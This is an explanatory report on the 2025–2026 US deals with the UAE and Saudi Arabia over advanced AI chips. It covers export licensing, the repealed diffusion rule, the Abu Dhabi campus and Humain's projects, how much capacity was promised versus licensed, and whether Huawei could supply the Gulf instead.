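# The US–Gulf AI infrastructure deals: shared ownership or client relationship

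## Chips, export licences and the Gulf before May 2025

The US–Gulf AI infrastructure deals are agreements the United States reached with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia during President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. They would let the two monarchies buy large numbers of American AI chips in exchange for security commitments and investment in the United States. In Riyadh on 13 May, Humain, a Saudi state company launched the day before, announced purchases from the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, the largest outside the United States according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, and American companies are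 to operate the data centres. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the agreement a milestone towards "U.S. AI dominance".

These deals may be a step towards wider ownership of advanced AI, in which more states have lasting rights over computing capacity and a say in how people use it. Or the Gulf states may be paying for capacity that another government can withhold or withdraw. Which is closer to the truth depends largely on what the two Gulf states could get before May 2025, from whom, and at what price.

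On the Gulf side, companies close to the ruling families handle nearly everything. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, whose shareholders include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and, since 2024, Microsoft. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024 to buy stakes in AI firms and infrastructure. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. State and company are hard to separate here, but American officials do distinguish between them. In July 2026 they exempted the UAE's government agencies from chip licensing, but not its state-owned corporations (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

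### Chips, data centres and frontier models

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply very large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, and its successors, the B200 and GB300. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, together with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine. Builders usually state its size in electric power. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation think tank, calculated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million B200s, or about two kilowatts per chip (The National, 2025).

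A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers need chips both to train it and to run it for users. In training, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, over weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Once the model is running, every answer takes more chip time, so the need for compute (computing capacity, measured in chips or power) grows with the number of customers.

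A country with money and energy can hire engineers and put up buildings fairly quickly, but it has no quick substitute for advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those. Huawei sells a Chinese alternative in far smaller numbers. So a government that can stop Nvidia's sales to a country can hold back that country's plans to train or run large models at home, whatever its budget.

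The US government cannot so easily stop the country from using AI, because firms there can rent time on machines abroad or pay an American company for answers from a finished model. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts that American officials concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Until November 2026, US controls therefore covered where a chip was located and who received it, but limited who could use it remotely only if the conditions of a particular licence did so.

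### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system. The exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies for a licence. The exporter may be a server maker, a cloud company equipping its own building abroad, or Nvidia itself. The application identifies the item, quantity, recipient and end user. BIS estimates that filing takes 29.7 minutes, but the decision takes longer. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application alongside Commerce, and they refer disagreements to more senior committees.

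Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the chip and the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and group D:4 is for countries that concern Washington over missile technology. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in it. BIS later used the same groups to decide where AI chips needed a licence, so the two countries became subject to chip licensing because they were on a list designed for rockets and drones. The UAE left the group only in July 2026.

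Officials can attach conditions to an export licence that go well beyond a promise not to resell. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from American buyers, and the recipient must check its own customers so that no barred party gains access over a network.

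American jurisdiction continues after the chips arrive. The regulations cover exports, re-exports to a third country, and transfers between owners within the same country. A Gulf company that owns a licensed chip may therefore still need US government permission to sell it to another company in the same country. The Commerce Department can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Revocation stops further shipments, though it does not recover chips already running in Abu Dhabi. Those further shipments matter a great deal because AI chips become outdated quickly.

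It is less obvious why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan. One reason, for an Nvidia chip, is that an American company designed it and sells it. The foreign direct product rule reaches further. It puts an item made abroad under US export law if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC etches its chips with American machines, among others, and its customers design them with American software. A non-American designer who ordered an equivalent chip from TSMC would therefore generally face the same controls. BIS has kept enlarging this family of rules, for instance in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). When it removed other controls in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the version for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's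 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The chip controls began with China. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to any part of China, and it also controlled the equipment for making them. Its stated aim, repeated in a later notice, was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

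BIS measures how advanced a chip is by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The 2022 control applied only to chips that met a threshold of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

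In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test from its chip export rules and extended the rules to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described the package at the time as an attempt to close loopholes in the previous year's rules. One loophole was that a Chinese firm that could not import a chip might still get it through a third country. The new rules, in force from 17 November 2023, extended licensing to countries in group D:4, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and to two related groups. They also required a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever in the world that company wanted the chips. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that it still enforces this second requirement.

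Before the United States required export licences for advanced chips sold to the Gulf, a company in Abu Dhabi with enough money could generally buy the best chips on the market. Under the licence requirement, each large purchase needed a decision in Washington, and officials there could ask what the buyer would do in return.

### Microsoft and G42, April 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a UAE-based AI company, for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, as Arab News' *Microsoft to invest $1.5bn in UAE-based AI firm G42* (2024) reported, and the two companies backed a $1 billion fund for developers.

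The transaction differed from an ordinary investment because it came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft (2024) describes the agreement, despite its treaty-like name, as a binding one through which the companies' partnership gives the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of the technology. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the agreement's subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and adds that American lawmakers and national security officials had direct input into it. Private companies, one of which sat on the other's board, thus took on duties that served a government's export policy.

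G42 had already said it would cut its links with Chinese hardware suppliers because of American concerns that it was too close to the Chinese government, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*. It removed Huawei equipment from its operations, and by February 2024 its investment arm had sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

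This first exchange of access for conditions moved ownership from the Gulf to the United States, as Microsoft acquired part of G42, the leading Emirati AI firm, and G42 gained a better claim to American technology. A 2026 Next Web article about reported talks on selling a majority of G42 to American companies argues that each concession has secured only temporary permission. This slightly understates the benefits of the 2024 agreement, which also brought G42 a large sum of money and a partner with customers around the world. But Microsoft's shares had no end date, while every further delivery of chips to the UAE still needed an American licence.

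### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), which would have sorted countries into three tiers for AI chip exports. Eighteen close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and France, were exempt from the limits. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not receive any chips. About 120 countries in between faced a cap, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in this middle tier.

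According to the hardware news site 3DTested, the rule let a middle-tier country import up to 50,000 H100s or their equivalent, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security requirements could apply for a separate status that let it buy up to 320,000. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. Unlike the arrangements that followed, the rule did not require buyers to invest in the United States.

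With Commerce's approval, an American cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon could equip data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and put no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. In the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) treats these ceilings as central planning that pushed friendly governments towards other suppliers. The argument for the ceilings was that they would have kept most frontier computing in the United States and allied countries, and given other countries a reason to adopt American security standards.

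By a rough calculation, the caps would have allowed the Gulf only a small fraction of the 2.5 million B200s that Heim thought the Abu Dhabi campus could hold. A B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 B200s, or less than 1 per cent of that total. Even the 320,000 H100s open to an approved company come to about 6 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the caps ran only to 2027, the campus will take years to fill, and American cloud companies could have added capacity under their own percentage limits. Still, nobody could have planned a campus of that size under the rule as written.

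On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day. Industry and several of America's partners had protested against the rule. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later wrote that the decision let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as it otherwise would have.

Settling the diffusion rule's legal status took another eighteen months. Commerce drafted a replacement that would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. In May 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was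 itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also ended the first American export controls on model weights, which the diffusion rule had introduced for the most powerful closed models.

The decision of May 2025 removed the cap on chip sales to the Gulf, but BIS still required a licence for chips bound for countries in group D:4. The cap had also served as an allowance, because BIS had said that it would normally approve sales below it. Without it, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had no published limit or entitlement, and each had to negotiate with the Trump administration over how many chips it could buy.

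## What was agreed and what has been delivered

With the diffusion rule gone, the UAE and Saudi Arabia made separate and quite different deals with Washington. The UAE has a framework agreement between governments, one very large project and, since July 2026, a favourable entry in the US export regulations. Saudi Arabia has a looser memorandum and many company announcements. In both countries, the figures that drew the most attention in 2025 have the weakest legal standing, and little of the promised capacity was running at the start of December 2026.

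### The Abu Dhabi campus

The American and Emirati governments call their agreement the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Outsiders know its contents mainly from official summaries, which describe intentions and are not legally enforceable. The US Department of Commerce's summary of 15 May 2025 describes a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, including 1 gigawatt in the first phase, powered by a mix of nuclear, solar and gas. American hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres, would use the campus to reach the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The department said the computing capacity was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", so American companies were the default users from the start and an Emirati provider needed approval to join them.

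In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House statement in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. This too is an official summary, and under its wording a loan to a developer in Texas would count as much as a building owned by an Emirati fund. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, estimates the capital cost of 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts in the United States would cost about $190 billion, or 14 per cent of the $1.4 trillion that, according to the UAE Embassy, the country has committed to the American economy over ten years.

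The best-known number in the deal, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes from press reports. MEED traced it to reports by Reuters and other outlets of a pending agreement that would start in 2025. It also noted that the White House and State Department statements did not specify which chips the campus would use. Reuters reported that a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. That division is uncertain, since Epoch AI writes only that reported agreements suggest "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 chips a year. The rule that BIS eventually issued contains no such quota.

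The first project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the American data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador in Washington named the partners as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it on a site leased from G42's cloud business, according to *OpenAI*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel. OpenAI treats the project as part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help governments build AI infrastructure at home (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The leases and supply contracts presumably bind the companies that signed them, but the companies have announced only the partnership and its size, not who may withdraw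 or at what cost.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the campus after Iranian attacks on the Gulf (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single 10-square-mile site. The first gigawatt, which Reuters put at $30 billion, would go ahead at the original location with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review.

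### Humain's agreements and the Saudi partnership

Saudi Arabia's first deals were with companies, and the government agreement followed six months later. In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain announced data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The AMD agreement was to invest up to $10 billion in data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States (TradeArabia, *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse*, 2026). Amazon and Humain announced a plan to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", in addition to the cloud region Amazon was already building in the kingdom.

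The numbers grew at an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. Nvidia and Humain now spoke of up to 600,000 chips over three years, some of them for sites in the United States. Amazon and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, some made by Nvidia and some by Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Humain to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. All of these are announcements by the parties, and nearly all say "up to", which sets a maximum but no minimum. Each shipment of chips into the country also still needed an American licence.

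The two governments signed the Strategic AI Partnership on 18 November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. The White House described it as a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. Governments normally use such memorandums to record their intentions without taking on legal obligations. The White House summary included no quantity of chips and no promise to match Saudi capacity with capacity in the United States, although the crown prince raised a general pledge to invest in the American economy from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

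Humain's plans have kept growing. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that the company was planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, described the work as on schedule despite the war with Iran, and hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Humain is also preparing to list its shares but has given no definite date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A prospectus would normally have to describe the company's most important contracts, so outsiders would learn far more from it about Humain's firm orders than they have from the announcements.

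### The licences in order

Microsoft was first. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let the company build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft intended to supply as GB300s. One GB300 performs roughly eight times as many operations per second as an A100, so the second licence covers only about 7,500 GB300s. The chips were for Microsoft's own cloud, so the same American company was both exporter and user.

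In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued its first licences under the May agreement, after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. The licences covered Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none for G42. Microsoft's September licence may be one of them. No court could have enforced the pledge to match capacity, but this sequence suggests that the Commerce Department could enforce it by waiting for the investment before releasing the chips.

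The first large approval for companies that belong to the Gulf states came on 19 November 2025, the day after the Saudi memorandum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the figure as 35,000 each rather than 35,000 between them. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), published the next morning, gave the same figure, so the total was up to 70,000.

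The approvals were announced before their conditions were fully settled. They depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the U.S. Department of Commerce said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about these. A licence also does not require anyone to buy or sell. Six months passed before Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed, in May 2026, that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. In the remarks published by the UAE Embassy, he gave no number but said more were on the way.

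In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, from country group D:4 to A:5, a group of trusted partners, and published a list of parties in the UAE that may receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The list in the Federal Register covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, although BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX. The rule sets no limit on how many chips a listed party may receive, so for a time it removed G42's previous limit of 35,000.

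Under the rule, approval for G42 and Core42 lapses automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To keep it, the two companies must become US companies before that date, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). If they do not, the Federal Register text says they have to apply again. The commerce secretary would then decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role in that decision to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review ordinary licence applications. The approvals for the eight American companies and the Emirati ministries have no expiry date.

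Everyone on the list must still meet other conditions. The recipient and every end user must have approval. Covington points out that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applies. An exporter also needs a licence for chips that will train models for Chinese parties if it has reason to know of a military-intelligence or weapons use.

This rule has more legal force than any other document in either deal. It binds exporters, and BIS must follow it as long as it stands. But BIS issued it without advance notice or public comment, relying on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and could use the same exemption to amend or withdraw it. The rule still improved the UAE's position, because a private licence for G42 would have been even easier to revoke.

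Saudi Arabia is not on the list, so xAI's project with Humain needs a licence, whereas an American company such as xAI can send chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without one. The Saudi licences are hard to follow from outside, as Humain's latest purchase shows. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 chips. Deployment would begin in the last quarter of 2026 with Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, and continue in 2027 with the newer Vera Rubin systems. The 27,000 chips are fewer than the 35,000 that Commerce approved, but Commerce counts in GB300-equivalents. A Vera Rubin chip counts as more than one, and AMD chips that Humain already runs may have used up part of the allowance. Humain may need a further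 licence, or may have one that neither side has announced.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States has also set up two wider frameworks since the May 2025 visit. One of them, Pax Silica, is a State Department initiative on the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips and computing. The UAE signed its declaration on 14 January 2026. The UAE Embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as fellow participants, but not Saudi Arabia. The declaration is a published political text about cooperation, and the UAE received no chips for signing it. The UAE did gain a place in a group with countries that make products essential to the AI industry, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

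Companies, rather than countries, take part in the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 and told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can then support a chosen package with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Each proposal must name its target countries and state which companies will build, own and operate the data centres. The order leaves ownership open, so a Gulf company could in principle own the building or the chips. The order binds only American agencies, and every package must still comply with export controls.

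When the US Department of Commerce approved the chips for G42 and Humain, it promised to keep supporting exports of the "American AI technology stack" to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This promise offers help to sellers but gives buyers no right to delivery. The UAE has also gone further than Saudi Arabia in the military field. In July 2026, it set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi with US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, to speed up military uses of AI.

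### From gigawatts to chips

Governments announce data centres in gigawatts and license them in chips, so comparing a promise with a permission takes a conversion. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72. A rack draws somewhere around 135 to 140 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip once the processors and networking that serve it are included. Cooling and electrical losses bring the figure to roughly 2.4 kilowatts. Then:

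- 1 gigawatt ÷ 2.4 kilowatts ≈ 417,000 chips
- 35,000 chips × 2.4 kilowatts = 84 megawatts
- 70,000 chips × 2.4 kilowatts = 168 megawatts

The figure of 2.4 kilowatts per chip is approximate. Lennart Heim's estimate for the campus, which Economy Middle East also reported, works out at 2 kilowatts per B200. Humain's October plan works out at 3.1 kilowatts per chip, perhaps because Vera Rubin systems draw more power or because the company rounded up its megawatts. At those rates, 35,000 chips need between 70 and about 110 megawatts. The conclusions below would hold at either end of that range.

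The chips that the US Commerce Department approved in November 2025 would use only a small share of the promised capacity. G42's 35,000 chips would take up 8 per cent of the power of Stargate UAE and less than 2 per cent of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. The first 200 megawatts alone have room for about 83,000. In Saudi Arabia, the 500 megawatts planned with xAI would need about 208,000 GB300s, six times the number approved for Humain. Together, the 70,000 approved chips would use about 1.5 per cent of the 11 gigawatts that the two countries say they will build, counting the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's planned 6 gigawatts.

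The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year looks more sensible by this arithmetic. Each year's chips would need 1.2 gigawatts and the campus would be full in a little over four years, which suggests that whoever drafted the quota had the 5-gigawatt plan in mind. G42's fifth of the quota would add 240 megawatts a year. Reuters reported early on, according to SiliconANGLE, that the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE would hold about 100,000 chips, but those chips would need only a quarter of that power. The number probably refers to the first phase or to one year's deliveries.

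Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 1 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2028, with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s. A site of that size filled with GB300s would provide only about half as much, since each GB300 is worth around two and a half H100s. The projection therefore depends on G42 and its partners filling much of the site with chips more advanced than those Commerce approved in 2025. Under the July rule, they could import such chips freely today, but after April 2027 G42 could do so only if it had become an American company or won a new approval.

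### What was running in December 2026

At the start of December, no hall at Stargate UAE was confirmed to be operating. The ambassador announced in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and the target year has not changed since. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to start operating before the end of the year, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 for the first 200 megawatts. The UAE Embassy for a while gave a 2026 target of 500 megawatts, then went back to 200. On 23 November, Epoch AI, which follows the site through satellite images and company statements, still listed it as under construction. When it opens, OpenAI will be the main user, on chips that Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own. Larry Ellison, Oracle's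 chairman, has said that the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

Microsoft uses its older capacity in the UAE to run its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others for its cloud customers. A separate 200-megawatt expansion with a data centre subsidiary of G42 is under way and was due to begin operating before the end of 2026.

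Saudi Arabia has new AI chips in operation, though fewer than the announcements might suggest. At the end of August, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chip were live and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Amazon's Saudi cloud region was also ready to launch in 2026, according to Combs (*Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia added 84 megawatts to their deal. If the plan holds, 50 of those megawatts will serve an American customer that Humain has not named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

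| Project | Promised | Licensed | Shipped | Running, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW, with 1 GW first | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 (about 84 MW); since July 2026 no limit for listed parties, until April 2027 for G42 | First batch by May 2026, number not given | None confirmed; 200 MW due by the end of the year |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 MW expansion with G42 | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s by September 2025; no limit since July 2026 | At least the first 21,500 A100-equivalents | Existing cloud capacity |
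| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips, some in the US | 35,000 GB300-equivalents (about 84 MW) | Number not given | No confirmed figure |
| Humain with AMD | Up to $10 billion of investment | No separate figure announced | Yes, number not given | MI355X systems, size not given |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | None announced | None reported | None reported |
| Humain with Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips | None announced | None reported | None reported |

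Humain's borrowing is a better guide to its near-term pace than its targets are. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund, as Arab News reported in *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts, which would be around 10,000 GB300s. The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. Nexithon Technologies reads this as a bet that grid connections will soon be scarcer than chips. Another reason to build the grid first is that Saudi Arabia can put up its own power lines without asking Washington, and they will outlast several generations of chips.

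All 70,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would equal about 175,000 H100s. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, alone had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in the spring of 2026, when it was running at 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected that the site would reach 1.2 gigawatts and a million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, about six times the amount approved for the two Gulf companies.

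The 70,000 chips would make up an even smaller share of the computing power deployed for AI worldwide, roughly 0.4 per cent. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the more than 60 largest AI data centres open or under construction in July 2026 held the equivalent of some 12 million H100s, about 27 per cent of the worldwide total. If Stargate UAE reached its full gigawatt in early 2028, it would have 2 million H100-equivalents, twice what Epoch AI projected for Abilene. But OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, is due to have 4.2 million by the end of that year, although Epoch AI found no capacity running there in the spring.

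## The American argument for and against the deals

The dispute in Washington has been about many more chips than the 70,000 that Commerce approved in November 2025. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that, during Trump's Gulf visit in May 2025, the administration was considering exports of more than 1 million advanced chips to the UAE. The administration had published little about who would use the chips or for what, and supporters and opponents outside it were arguing about a plan whose terms they had not seen.

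David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has defended the deals more often than anyone. He argues that the Gulf states want large data centres and will get them from someone. "I think China would love to make these deals," he said in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. In July 2025 he added a diplomatic reason, saying that the United States already had a hostile Iran on one side of the Gulf and asking, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National, 2025). By March 2026 he was calling the sales to the UAE a turning point in making American technology the dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

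Nvidia and Microsoft also pushed for looser rules on sales to friendly countries such as the UAE, as Combs notes. Both stood to gain business, as did OpenAI, which will be the main user of Stargate UAE. Their interest is a good reason to check the facts behind the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The Gulf states can build data centers and power stations without American permission, but they cannot make the advanced chips the data centers need. This part of Sacks's case therefore depends on whether China could supply those chips.

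### Whether China could supply the Gulf

In 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B processors to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Thailand, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*. It approached the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in Abu Dhabi, among others, but interest was limited and nobody had finalised a deal. Trump officials who favoured the Gulf projects saw these offers as another reason to hurry, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported.

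The offer was far smaller than the American one. A 910B performs roughly as many operations per second as Nvidia's A100, so 5,000 of them would equal about 625 GB300s, less than 2 per cent of the 35,000 that Commerce later approved for G42.

Estimates of Huawei's total output support the same conclusion. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made deliberately generous assumptions: Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, it would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's share falls while its output rises because Nvidia sells more chips each year and each new generation is much faster. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI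 identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as the main limit, even after allowing for stockpiled and smuggled supplies.

Stargate UAE alone could absorb nearly all of this. The site is projected to have 2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei could match that only by sending Abu Dhabi all 2 million chips that CFR assumed for 2026, and each would have to equal an H100, which even Huawei's better chip, the 910C, does not.

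SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, is more optimistic about Huawei. It forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, would soon stop being the bottleneck. Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, and SMIC would have advanced capacity for 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. This forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because it concerns processors, while Epoch AI's concerns memory. Huawei needs both for a working chip, so the scarcer of the two limits how many chips it can sell.

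China also needs these chips at home. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that every chip sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be one fewer for a country with an acute shortage. Beijing might accept that loss for a prestigious customer, and it could spare several thousand chips for a showcase in Riyadh. American sales to China could make such exports easier by relieving the shortage. Washington still allows some sales to China of the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell, but Nvidia has stopped making them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

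Chinese companies are better placed in cloud services, which need far fewer chips than training a frontier model. The Emirati government platform TAMM runs on Tencent Cloud, and Huawei Cloud has been helping the Saudi government with a data project in Riyadh, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. If the United States had refused the deals, American companies might well have lost government customers like these, but Chinese companies would not have built their own version of the 5-gigawatt campus, at least before 2028.

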